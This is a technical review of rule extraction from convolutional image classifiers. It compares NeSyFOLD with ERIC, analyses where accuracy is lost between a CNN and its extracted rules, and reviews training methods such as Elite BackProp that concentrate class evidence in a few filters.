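The 2023 workshop paper gives a ratio of 0.5 and a tail of 0.01 for its printed rule sets. If the tail is a share of the training images, each rule or exception for P3.1 had to cover at least 120 of them. The printed rule sets are smaller and a few points less accurate than the averages over NeSyFOLD's repeated runs. For P3.1, the printed set has a size of 19 and an accuracy of 80%, compared with averages of 49 and 84%. For desert roads, driveways and forest roads, the figures are 16 and 83%, compared with 45 and 86%. The tail may explain these differences, but the paper doesn't give the tail for the repeated runs, so there may be other causes.

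### NeSyFOLD against ERIC

Padalkar and colleagues compared ERIC and NeSyFOLD on seven data sets. ERIC's code is proprietary, so they took its results from Townsend's papers. They used the same architecture and similar training settings, and they report averages over five runs. Each cell gives ERIC's result first and NeSyFOLD's second.

| Set | Accuracy | Fidelity | Different predicates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
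| P2 | 89% / 92% | 89% / 93% | 11 / 16 | 52 / 28 |
| P3.1 | 81% / 84% | 82% / 85% | 33 / 28 | 118 / 49 |
| P3.2 | 90% / 92% | not reported / 94% | 33 / 16 | 127 / 26 |
| P3.3 | 75% / 79% | not reported / 83% | 44 / 32 | 176 / 60 |
| P5 | 63% / 64% | 65% / 67% | 57 / 56 | 171 / 131 |
| P10 | 36% / 42% | 39% / 46% | 85 / 84 | 208 / 131 |
| GT43 | 73% / 75% | 73% / 75% | 232 / 206 | 626 / 418 |

NeSyFOLD was more accurate than ERIC on every set, though often by only one to three points. Its rule sets were between 23% and 80% smaller. The paper gives a mean fidelity of 70% for ERIC and 78% for NeSyFOLD, but ERIC's mean leaves out P3.2 and P3.3, on which NeSyFOLD did well. On the five sets with figures for both systems, the mean is 70% for ERIC and 73% for NeSyFOLD.

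Part of the difference in size comes from notation. For the eight invented images, the tree and the FOLD-SE-M rules assign the same class to every combination of the three bits, but the tree has a size of 12 and the rules have a size of 6. The tree's rules repeat the conditions near the root for each path. In NeSyFOLD's list, a rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, and the size doesn't count these implicit conditions. On P5 and P10, the two systems used almost the same number of different predicates, although NeSyFOLD's rule sets were 23% and 37% smaller. On P3.2, however, NeSyFOLD also used half as many predicates, which notation can't explain. The shorter list helps less when someone reads only the rule that produced a prediction, because that rule's meaning depends on the earlier ones.

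The accuracy results don't isolate the rule learner either, because the two systems also differ in their starting weights, norms, thresholds and training labels. Still, a better CNN can't fully explain one result in the workshop paper. On desert roads, driveways and streets, ERIC's rules were 76% accurate and its CNN 93%, a gap of 17 points. NeSyFOLD's rules were 88% accurate, so its gap was at most 12 points even if its CNN made no mistakes. In the same paper, ERIC was more accurate on two sets, by one point on MNIST and by 36% to 20% on P10, where failed runs lowered NeSyFOLD's average. The later comparison leaves out MNIST and uses the selected training images for P10.

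A cleaner test would give both learners the same true-or-false values. Wang and Gupta ran a similar comparison on 18 ordinary data tables, where FOLD-SE and a decision tree both averaged 88% accuracy. The trees averaged 649 nodes, while FOLD-SE's rule sets averaged 9 predicates. But the trees had no evident depth limit, and some grew to about 4,000 nodes, so trees restricted like ERIC's would have compared better on size.

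### Do short rules have to be less accurate?

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) still treats this as the general trend and examines whether FOLD-SE could be an exception.

Replacing dense layers with rules probably involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because dense layers can combine hundreds of graded values that may each be only weak evidence. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 101 filters, and each filter's bit independently points to the right class on 60% of images. A majority vote of all 101 filters, which a weighted sum with equal weights can compute, is right on 98% of images. A rule set that uses only five of the filters can't do better than 68%. To reproduce the full vote, a plain list of rules would need one rule for every possible set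 of 51 active filters, or about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> rules.

If one filter indicated the right class on 97% of images, a rule with a single condition would be nearly as accurate as the vote. The accuracy lost by using short rules therefore depends on whether a few filters contain most of the information about the class or many filters contain a little each.

The learner may also fail to find a good short rule set that exists. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, point out that rule-based models are hard to optimise because their parameters and structures are discrete. In a dense layer, a small change to a weight changes the output slightly, and the training algorithm uses this to work out which way to adjust the weight. A condition can't be adjusted gradually in this way because it is either in a rule or not. FOLD-SE-M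 adds the condition that looks best at the time and never replaces it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mainly concerns structured data, or tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared the columns carefully. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted re-arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts. She also argued more generally that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

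Across 17 tabular datasets, FOLD-SE's average accuracy was 88%, the same as for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and slightly above the 86% of a small neural network. Short rules can be more accurate than larger models on new data because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. On a dataset of credit-card customers, rules with three predicates were 82% accurate, while a decision tree with almost 3,900 nodes was 73% accurate.

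But there are exceptions among the tables too. On recordings of electrical activity in the brain, FOLD-SE was 67% accurate with 12 predicates, while a tree with 1,142 nodes was 85% accurate. On Avila, a table with 12 classes, FOLD-RM was 33% accurate and XGBoost 100%. Some of the comparisons that favour rules are also unreliable. The FOLD-RM paper reports 29% accuracy for XGBoost on a table of dry beans, but the later FOLD-SE paper reports 93% for XGBoost on the same table, slightly higher than for the rules. The earlier figure is probably due to a poor set-up.

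Rudin's evidence doesn't carry over directly to filters. It comes from data with columns such as "age" and "previous offences", which people chose because each was likely to matter. The 512 filters of VGG16 weren't chosen this way, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to concentrate the evidence for a class in a few of them. For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. These networks add up graded similarity scores, so they don't show that a few true-or-false values are enough.

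With the filters fixed, the results for images suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since ERIC's accuracy rose when its rules were allowed to be longer. Changing the features can weaken this trade-off, as averaging similar filters did on P2. Retraining the CNN with Elite BackProp, which concentrates each class in a few filters, cut the size of NeSyFOLD's rules on P2 from 28 to 12 with no loss of accuracy.

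## Measuring how much accuracy each step costs

On the seven image sets, NeSyFOLD's rules were between 4 and 28 points less accurate than the CNNs they came from. Each gap combines several losses because the system discards where and how strongly each filter responded, stops using weighted sums, and keeps the list of rules short. To measure how much each change reduces accuracy, a researcher would have to make the changes one at a time and test a classifier after each.

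### A sequence of five classifiers

The sequence below would measure how much accuracy is lost at each step for a network like VGG16. A linear classifier is a single dense layer with one weighted sum per class.

| Classifier | Input | What this step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original CNN | 25,088 values | |
| Linear classifier on norms | 512 norms | position, and the hidden dense layers |
| Linear classifier on bits | 512 bits | strength |
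| Unrestricted decision tree | 512 bits | weighted sums |
| Short rule set | a few of the 512 bits | length |

The drops in accuracy from row to row add up to the gap between the CNN and the rules. On GT43, the CNN was 98% accurate and NeSyFOLD's rules 75%. If the three classifiers in between reached 95%, 88% and 80% (invented figures), accuracy would fall by 3, 7, 8 and 5 points over the four steps. If the first step lost a lot of accuracy, giving the rules some information about position might help. If the loss were large at the last step, a user could regain accuracy by accepting a longer list.

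The sequence needs only one trained CNN. A researcher would run the images through it once, store the norms, and fit the remaining classifiers to the stored values. Using the same CNN throughout matters because results vary from one training run to the next. Padalkar and colleagues report a spread of ±3 points for NeSyFOLD's rules on P3.1 and P5, and ±4 on GT43. If each classifier came from a separately trained network, this variation could easily hide a two-point loss at one step.

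The tree is the least reliable part of the sequence. With no limit on its depth, a tree can express any decision that depends on the bits, including one based on a weighted sum. But it may instead memorise the few thousand training images, in which case shorter rules can be more accurate. Pruning the tree using validation images would reduce this problem.

The ERIC paper by Townsend and colleagues and the 2024 and 2025 papers on NeSyFOLD report accuracy only for the CNN and the final rules, not for the steps in between. The 2025 paper by Padalkar and colleagues names binarisation after training as the root cause of the loss, but those two accuracies aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the other steps. The available evidence on individual steps comes from other networks and other tasks.

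### ERIC's ten road tasks

The accuracies before and after extraction are still informative when they are available for enough tasks. The table gives both, measured on the test images, for the ten road tasks on which Townsend and colleagues tried ERIC, sorted by the size of the gap.

| Classes | CNN | Rules | Gap | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 0.1 | 196 |
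| driveway, forest road, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 2.0 | 167 |
| desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 4.4 | 127 |
| desert road, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 7.5 | 194 |
| desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 8.6 | 171 |
| desert road, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 176 |
| driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 10.1 | 197 |
| forest road, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 15.5 | 185 |
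| desert road, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 17.2 | 183 |
| driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 21.3 | 181 |

The average accuracy gap is 9.5 points, but it ranges from almost nothing to 21 points with the same architecture, thresholds and depth limit. Most of the rule sets are about the same size, so size can't explain the range. The loss must depend heavily on which classes the rules have to separate.

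Streets seem to be a large part of the difficulty. The rules are on average 12.7 points less accurate than the CNN on the six tasks with streets, and 4.8 points less accurate on the four without. The CNN does better on tasks with streets, averaging 90% against 85% on the others, while the rules do slightly worse, averaging 77% against 80%. This is perhaps because streets look so varied. Townsend and colleagues found separate filters that responded to walls, cars and crowds in street images. A weighted sum can add up whatever signs of a street are present, but rules need a separate line for each useful combination. Driveways also have cars and walls, which would explain why the average gap is 16 points on the three tasks with both driveways and streets.

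For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the gap of 0.1 points leaves room for a fidelity of anything from 63% to 99.9%.

The CNNs classified 98% of the training images correctly on average, and the rules only 81%. Few images are likely to share all 512 bits, so a tree without a depth limit could probably have fitted nearly all of them. The rules' low score therefore suggests that the later steps lost accuracy because of the limit on rule length or the tree learner's choice of filters. It doesn't show how well a deeper tree would classify new images. The CNNs' accuracy was 10 points lower on test images than on training images, while the rules' was about 2 points lower, so part of the CNNs' advantage on the training images was memorisation.

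Townsend and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer and a depth of 5 because these settings gave the best validation accuracy. With them, accuracy on validation images fell by 10 points, compared with an average of about 15 across all the layers and depths they tried. Since 5 was the greatest depth they tried, the table doesn't show where longer rules would stop improving accuracy.

Townsend and colleagues also converted several convolutional layers at once. To convert layers 12 and 13 of VGG16, ERIC binarises layer 12 and learns rules that predict the bit of each filter in layer 13. The class rules then use these predicted bits, so an error in one layer passes to the next. On desert roads, forest roads and streets, accuracy fell as they moved the starting point back from layer 13 to layer 8, and the number of predicates grew exponentially. To keep the rules manageable, they raised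 the stopping ratio of the trees from 1% to 10%. The results for several layers therefore also reflect coarser trees than those used for the table.

### What position and strength are worth

An experiment by Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, comes close to measuring how much accuracy the first two steps lose. They used a network with five convolutional layers, the last of which had 256 filters, each producing a 6 by 6 feature map. They trained the network on ImageNet, then fitted linear classifiers to its features for PASCAL, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object.

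The measure of success was mean average precision. For each kind of object, the classifier ranks all the photographs by its score for that object, and average precision is 100 if every photograph with the object ranks above every photograph without it. These values are then averaged over all kinds of object. Because the result measures ranking rather than the share of correct classifications, a point on this scale isn't the same as a point of accuracy.

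| Input to the linear classifier | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Second dense layer | 74.1 |
| Second dense layer, as bits | 73.7 |
| First dense layer | 71.7 |
| First dense layer, as bits | 71.5 |
| Last convolutional layer, all 9,216 values | 65.6 |
| Last convolutional layer, all values as bits | 60.8 |
| Last convolutional layer, largest value per map | 62.5 |

Keeping only the largest value in each feature map removes information about position and lowers accuracy by 3.1 points. Binarisation, which turns every value into a bit, keeps position but removes strength, and lowers accuracy by 4.8 points. Agrawal and colleagues call the effect of binarisation negligible, which fits the dense layers much better than the last convolutional layer, where systems like NeSyFOLD binarise. Skipping the dense layers lowers accuracy more than either change, since a linear classifier is 8.5 points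 less accurate on the last convolutional layer than on the second dense layer.

This suggests that the hidden dense layers could account for a good part of the accuracy gap even before binarisation. However, the convolutional layers in this experiment were not trained on PASCAL. Padalkar and colleagues trained their VGG16 on the classes that the rules later had to separate, so its last convolutional layer could adapt to those classes, and the dense layers may contribute less there.

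How much accuracy is lost by discarding position also depends on the task. When the classifier had to locate objects as well as name them, keeping only the largest value in each map reduced mean average precision from 47.6 to 25.4, while binarisation reduced it only to 45.7.

Agrawal and colleagues never removed position and strength together, as rule extraction does, and the accuracy lost by removing both is probably not just the sum of the two separate losses. They set a bit to 1 whenever a value is above zero, as about 28% of the values in the last convolutional layer are. That threshold works for single positions but would be nearly useless for a whole map, because most maps have at least one positive value. If the 36 positions were independent, only about one map in 100,000 would have none. Once position is removed, the threshold has to be higher than zero, and binarisation may lose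 more accuracy than it did with position kept.

In the same experiments, Agrawal and colleagues tested how widely the evidence for a class is spread across filters. They ranked the 256 filters by their weight in a linear classifier and retrained it with only the top-ranked ones. To reach 90% of the full performance, the classifier needed 15 filters for people, 20 for cats, 100 for cows and about 40 for the typical class. The classifier uses graded filter values and weights each one separately, so a rule set with two or three bits per class would start at a considerable disadvantage on features like these.

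### Fewer filters without bits

Later work shortened the list of features while keeping their strengths. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features of a trained network frozen and fitted a new decision layer in which most weights are zero. For a simple numerical target, their method chooses the weights *β* that minimise

average squared error / 2 + *λ* [ (1 − *α*) Σ*β*² / 2 + *α* Σ|*β*| ]

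The term with absolute values pushes weights to exactly zero, and a larger *λ* removes more of them. Classification uses a suitable measure of error instead of the squared error. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers with different values of *λ* and picked the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on validation images.

Their main image network was ResNet-50, which simplifies the comparison with rule extraction. ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 final feature maps into one number and passes the results to a single dense layer. The values in the maps are never negative, so this average is the activation norm that Elite BackProp uses. The original CNN is therefore already a linear classifier on norms, so the first step of the sequence loses no accuracy.

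On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell only from 74.0% with the original layer to 72.2% with the sparse layer, even though the sparse layer used just 20 to 30 features per class. On ten kinds of scene from Places, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%, partly because the selection rule accepts a less accurate layer if it is sparser.

Another test on the ten scenes suggests that such a large loss wasn't necessary. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten features with the largest weights in the original layer, its accuracy was 83.6%, no worse than with all 2,048. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, it was still 81.2%, so many features evidently carry the same information. Keeping so few features doesn't work as well for ImageNet's thousand classes, where the ten largest weights alone gave only 58.5%.

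Ten features for each of ten classes make at most 100 features. NeSyFOLD's rules for P10, which also has ten kinds of scene, used 84 different filters, yet they were 28 points less accurate than the CNN. The two experiments used different networks and possibly different classes, so one result can't simply be subtracted from the other. But it seems unlikely that the small number of filters alone caused most of the loss on P10. The bits and the form of the rules are more plausible causes.

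Sparse layers are also somewhat easier to interpret, even without binary features. Wong and colleagues showed people five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would match most strongly to that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original layer, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

### Why the prices depend on one another

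Wong and colleagues shortened the list before any binarisation, while the sequence of five classifiers shortens it afterwards. The order affects the result. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, and each filter's bit independently points to the right class on 75% of images. A majority vote of three bits is then right 84.4% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 96.6% of the time.

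For comparison, suppose the norms behind these bits follow normal distributions of equal variance, one for each class, with the threshold halfway between them. The best classifier on the norms then adds them up. The last column of the table gives the size of a rule set that reproduces the majority vote for one class and treats the other as the default. If *M* filters out of *N* make a majority, the size is *M* times the number of ways to choose *M* filters from *N*. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) use this formula to measure complexity in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*.

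| Filters | Sum of norms | Majority of bits | Size as plain rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 87.9% | 84.4% | 6 |
| 5 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 30 |
| 11 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 2,772 |

With a single filter, binarisation doesn't reduce accuracy, because summing one norm also amounts to comparing it with a threshold. With three filters, it reduces accuracy by 3.5 points. Two more bits would more than make up for that, but the rule set would grow from 6 predicates to 30. The same loss of information can therefore appear as lower accuracy or a longer rule set, depending on which the researcher holds fixed.

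The accuracy lost at each step also depends on the order of the steps. Going from eleven norms to three bits loses 14.4 points. If binarisation comes first, it accounts for 2.2 of these points and brevity for 12.2. If brevity comes first, binarisation accounts for 3.5 and brevity for 10.9. A careful study would measure both orders, or at least say which one it used.

The sizes in the table also depend on the rule language. A language that allows conditions such as "at least 6 of these 11 filters are active" needs one line where plain rules need 2,772 predicates. That line is not necessarily as clear to a reader as a rule with one or two conditions.

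### Which layers rules can describe

Odense and d'Avila Garcez used rules of exactly this form, known as M-of-N rules, to test how well each layer of a CNN lends itself to description. Their method takes one unit at a time:

1. It chooses a threshold for the unit that reveals as much as possible about the class the network predicts.
2. It chooses a threshold for each of the unit's inputs that reveals as much as possible about whether the unit is active.
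3. It negates the inputs with negative weights and sorts all inputs by the size of their weights.
4. It tries every rule "at least *M* of the first *N* inputs" and keeps the one with the lowest sum of error and *β* times complexity.

The sorting leaves only about 8,000 rules to check for a unit with 128 inputs. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, and a larger *β* favours shorter rules.

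The first test used a small CNN trained on the MNIST digits, with two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. The output layer was by far the easiest to describe with rules. Rules extracted with a mild preference for shortness matched its units 98.7% of the time, at a complexity of 0.06. Removing that preference raised the match only to 99.6% and increased complexity to 0.7. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, short rules matched the output units 98.8% of the time.

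These percentages are less impressive than they look, because an output unit for one digit should be inactive on about 90% of images, and a rule that always answers "inactive" would be right that often. They also don't measure the accuracy of a complete classifier. If the rules for ten digits were each wrong on a different 1.3% of images, one of the ten answers would be wrong on 13% of images.

The hidden layers were harder to describe with rules, especially the dense layer of 128 units. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of its inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but have a noticeable effect together. Making the rules longer never removed the error completely. The researchers tentatively conclude that rules are impractical for describing the inside of a network, but allow that a more thorough search might find better ones.

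The activation function and the training method also affected how well rules described a network. In a network with the tanh activation function, which levels off for large inputs, the rules for the first three layers could be made much shorter with little loss of accuracy. In another network, the first three layers were trained to reproduce images before the output layer was trained to classify digits. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than those of the standard network, but no rules of any length described its output layer accurately. Extracting rules from the output layer therefore works well only in some networks.

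These results suggest that, for VGG16, rules would lose the least accuracy if they replaced only the last dense layer. Agrawal and colleagues found that dense layers lose almost no accuracy when binarised, which is consistent with this. ERIC and NeSyFOLD instead replace all three dense layers. The advantage is that their predicates refer to filters, which have feature maps showing where in a photograph they respond, while units in a dense layer have no such maps.

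### A network that already uses bits

*CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement so far of the accuracy lost at single steps. It works on the opposite half of the network from NeSyFOLD, keeping the trained final layer and using logical clauses about pixels to reconstruct the 256 bits that this layer receives. Chan and colleagues intend it as a tool for inspecting the last hidden layer, not as a replacement for the classifier.

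CRISP trains a separate Tsetlin machine for each of the 256 bits. A Tsetlin machine is a rule learner in which clauses vote for or against an answer. Each clause is a list of conditions such as "this pixel is brighter than this level" or its negation. With 50 clauses per machine, the complete system has 12,800, far more than a short rule set.

Chan and colleagues used two kinds of network, each with six convolutional and four dense layers before the output. One has binary weights but passes graded values between its hidden layers, while the other is fully binary and passes only signs between them. For the fully binary network, they fed the output layer three inputs: the original graded values of the last hidden layer, their signs, and the signs as reconstructed by the Tsetlin machines. The table gives the accuracy for each input, with the accuracy of the binary-weight network for comparison.

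| Data set | Binary weights only | Fully binary, graded values | Fully binary, signs | Fully binary, reconstructed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.65% | 98.98% | 98.98% | 84.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.20% | 87.83% | 87.83% | 78.41% |
| KMNIST | 98.86% | 96.93% | 96.93% | 58.80% |
| SVHN | 95.01% | 73.10% | not tested | not tested |
| CIFAR10 | 91.06% | 65.39% | not tested | not tested |

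KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters, SVHN of house numbers in street photographs, and CIFAR10 of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

Binarising the last hidden layer did not reduce accuracy on any of the three sets tested. It could not have done so, because the output layer of the fully binary network starts by reducing its inputs to signs, and so gives the same answer whether or not they are already binary. The result is therefore little guide to how much accuracy binarisation would lose in a network like VGG16, whose dense layers use graded values.

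Some of the accuracy loss now occurred during training. On CIFAR10, the fully binary network was 65.4% accurate, almost 26 points below the network with graded hidden values. The difference was 22 points on SVHN and less than one on MNIST. These differences overstate the loss from binarising only the last hidden layer, because the fully binary network uses signs in every hidden layer. The CIFAR10 figure comes from a retrained network, because Chan and colleagues could not recover the original run.

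Chan and colleagues could have used the network with graded hidden values to test post-hoc binarisation. They extracted signs from its last hidden layer too, but they report no accuracy for its output layer with those signs as input. That figure would show how much accuracy binarisation loses when a network has not been trained for it.

The large measured loss comes from reconstructing the bits. On MNIST, the clauses predicted 84% of the 256 bits correctly, and accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. On KMNIST, they predicted 74% correctly, and accuracy fell by 38 points. Always guessing each bit's more common value would be right about 65% of the time on average across the data sets.

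These losses also show the limits of the majority-vote calculation. One wrong bit moves each class score up or down by a fixed amount. If 40 wrong bits were scattered at random, their effects would mostly cancel out, and the right digit would usually still have the highest score. An accuracy of 85% suggests that the errors fall mostly on the same difficult images or push the scores in the same direction, in which case extra bits help less.

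CRISP's results come from a single training run per configuration, because a full run on CIFAR10 took more than 24 hours. On SVHN and CIFAR10, the clauses got between 68% and 73% of the bits right in the main experiment but between 80% and 92% in a separate comparison of ways to encode the pixels, and this difference is unexplained.

That comparison also accidentally tests the rule learner. In one encoding, the one-bit version records whether a pixel is brighter than half the maximum, and the two-bit version adds a second bit that is always 0. Both versions give the clauses the same information, yet the share of correct bits on SVHN fell from 85.7% to 80.0% with two bits. A second encoding has the same flaw, and there the share fell from 87.5% to 84.1%. Both encodings also did slightly worse with two bits on CIFAR10. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of this,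 but the share dropped in all four comparisons, which suggests that the useless inputs made learning harder and that a step can lower accuracy by several points without discarding information.

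## Training filters to respond to few classes

Short rules require the evidence for a class to be concentrated in a few filters, but ordinary training doesn't concentrate it. Several research groups have therefore added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to make each filter respond to only one class or a few.

### Earlier ways to tie filters to classes

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make each filter in the top convolutional layers respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. Their method assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. The loss favours feature maps with a single peak on images of that class, wherever the part is, and maps with no activity on all other images. The training images don't need part labels. Zhang and colleagues expected the network to become slightly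 worse at telling classes apart. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) applies the same loss to a CNN before explaining its predictions with a decision tree, so preparing the filters first predates Elite BackProp.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave each pair of filter and class a gate, which is a learned number between 0 and 1. During some passes through the training images, the network multiplies each feature map by its filter's gate for the image's true class. A filter whose gate for cats is near 0 then can't help recognise cats. A penalty keeps most gates small, but each filter always has at least one gate at 1. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the finished network runs without gates.

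To test how far this training concentrates the evidence for a class, Liang and colleagues removed the filters with large gates for planes from a network trained on CIFAR10. The network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to planes.

### How Elite BackProp works

Elite BackProp needs neither peaks nor gates. It adds a single penalty to one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, and computes it during training as follows:

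1. For each image *i*, it takes the activation norm *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> of every filter *j*.
2. It adds these norms to running totals for the image's class. *D*<sub>*cj*</sub> is the total for class *c* and filter *j*.
3. For each class, it ranks the filters by their totals. The top *K* filters are the elite of that class.
4. It penalises every filter outside the elite for responding to images of that class.

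The full loss is

loss = classification loss + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*cj*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>

where *c* is the class of image *i*. The weight *w*<sub>*cj*</sub> is 0 if filter *j* belongs to the elite of class *c*. Otherwise it is *D*<sub>*cj*</sub> divided by the total of the lowest-ranked elite filter.

Suppose *K* is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for bedrooms. The first two form the elite and have weights of 0. The third has a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and the fourth a weight of 8/80 = 0.1. If a bedroom photograph produces norms of 10, 8, 6 and 1, the penalty before multiplication by *λ* is 0.75 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The third filter, which ranked just below the elite, contributes 4.5 of this.

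Kasioumis and colleagues describe the weight as the probability that a filter is inactive for the class, but under their formula a filter that never responds to bedrooms would have a weight of 0 rather than 1. The penalty reduces the response to bedrooms of a filter ranked just below the elite, so its total grows more slowly and it becomes less likely to replace an elite filter.

*K* sets how many filters may respond freely to each class, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to classification errors. A filter can belong to the elites of several classes, so one tree filter can serve both forest roads and highways. Kasioumis and colleagues tried values of *K* from 10 to 300 and found that larger values led to rules with more filters and lower fidelity.

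The network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking all the norms in the penalised layer and compensating with larger weights in the next layer. If each filter has its own threshold, this would not change any bits. Kasioumis and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the next layer's weights. They left this limit out of their main experiments, and it made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

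### Roads and animals

Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method with a VGG16 they had first trained on ImageNet. One data set had three classes of road scene (forest road, highway and street) and 3,054 test images. The other had six kinds of animal from PASCAL and 1,399 test images. After training, they binarised the filters and grew a decision tree to predict the CNN's output.

They compared Elite BackProp with ordinary training and four other ways to make activity sparse, none of which uses the classes:

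- EASR penalises filters whose average activity differs from a low target.
- k-WTA keeps the highest activations in the layer for each image and sets the rest to zero.
- Duty Cycle does the same but favours filters that have not been active recently.
- Sparseout is a variant of dropout, which switches off random parts of a layer during training.

The tables give averages over three runs. Sparsity is the Hoyer measure, which is 0 when activity is evenly spread and 1 when it is as concentrated as possible. For the three road classes, the results were:

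| Training | CNN accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Different filters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.46% | 78.95% | 82.35% | 44 | 0.56 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.47% | 84.48% | 89.87% | 12 | 0.93 |
| EASR | 88.93% | 79.04% | 84.38% | 19 | 0.93 |
| k-WTA | 89.32% | 80.85% | 86.46% | 31 | 0.64 |
| Duty Cycle | 89.16% | 82.16% | 87.11% | 28 | 0.74 |
| Sparseout | 89.03% | 80.64% | 84.84% | 36 | 0.63 |

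For the six animals, they were:

| Training | CNN accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Different filters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.49% | 57.18% | 57.68% | 54 | 0.45 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.20% | 71.48% | 72.69% | 26 | 0.86 |
| EASR | 87.92% | 58.12% | 59.25% | 42 | 0.73 |
| k-WTA | 91.92% | 70.41% | 71.19% | 48 | 0.48 |
| Duty Cycle | 87.53% | 53.45% | 67.33% | 44 | 0.62 |
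| Sparseout | 92.20% | 66.98% | 68.26% | 39 | 0.49 |

On roads, Elite BackProp made the rules 5.5 points more accurate, but the CNN also improved by 2 points, so the accuracy gap between them narrowed from 8.5 points to 5. Longer training may explain part of the CNN's improvement. Kasioumis and colleagues trained all layers for 100 more passes with each sparse method, and it is unclear whether the ordinary CNN had the same extra training. On animals, the gap fell from 29 points to 18 but remained large.

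The row for Duty Cycle on animals can't be entirely right. The reported fidelity is 67%, but the CNN and the rules differ by 34 points in accuracy, so fidelity can be at most 66%.

### Sparse activity and class-specific activity

A filter that responds rarely may still not help identify the class. Suppose there are three equally common road classes and two filters that are each active on 10% of all images. The first responds to 30% of streets and to nothing else, and the second responds to 10% of the images in each class. The filters are equally sparse, but an active bit from the first identifies a street with certainty, while a bit from the second gives no information about the class on its own.

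On roads, EASR made activity as sparse as Elite BackProp did, and the rules needed only 19 filters instead of 44, but their accuracy was 79%, the same as after ordinary training. The other three methods, which like EASR ignore the classes, raised rule accuracy by 2 to 3 points with less sparse activity. Elite BackProp gained the most, at 5.5 points, though linking filters to classes is evidently not the only thing that helps.

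The results for animals support the same conclusion. With k-WTA, activity was hardly sparser than after ordinary training, but the rules were 13 points more accurate and came within about one point of Elite BackProp's. That one-point difference is about 15 test images, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. k-WTA also produced a more accurate CNN than Elite BackProp, but its 5-point advantage over the ordinary CNN seems too small to explain the whole gain in the rules. Neither sparsity as measured here nor a deliberate link between filters and classes explains the improvement.

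Elite BackProp has a clearer advantage in the number of filters, with 26 against 48 on animals and 12 against 31 on roads. But the tables don't show the best rules each method could produce, because Kasioumis and colleagues chose the settings by the CNN's validation accuracy and used sparsity only to decide between close results.

### Elite BackProp with NeSyFOLD

Padalkar and colleagues used the method to prepare filters for NeSyFOLD in their 2024 paper. After ordinary training, they trained each VGG16 for another 50 passes with Elite BackProp. They set *K* to 20 for P10 and GT43 and to 5 for the other sets, and *λ* to 0.005 throughout. Each cell gives the result after ordinary training, followed by the result after Elite BackProp, both averaged over five runs.

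| Set | Accuracy | Fidelity | Different filters | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 92% / 92% | 93% / 93% | 16 / 8 | 28 / 12 |
| P3.1 | 84% / 86% | 85% / 87% | 28 / 10 | 49 / 16 |
| P3.2 | 92% / 91% | 94% / 92% | 16 / 6 | 26 / 7 |
| P3.3 | 79% / 78% | 83% / 82% | 32 / 9 | 60 / 23 |
| P5 | 64% / 67% | 67% / 70% | 56 / 12 | 131 / 30 |
| P10 | 42% / 44% | 46% / 49% | 84 / 36 | 131 / 65 |
| GT43 | 75% / 85% | 75% / 85% | 206 / 58 | 418 / 99 |
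| Average | 75% / 78% | 78% / 80% | 63 / 20 | 120 / 36 |

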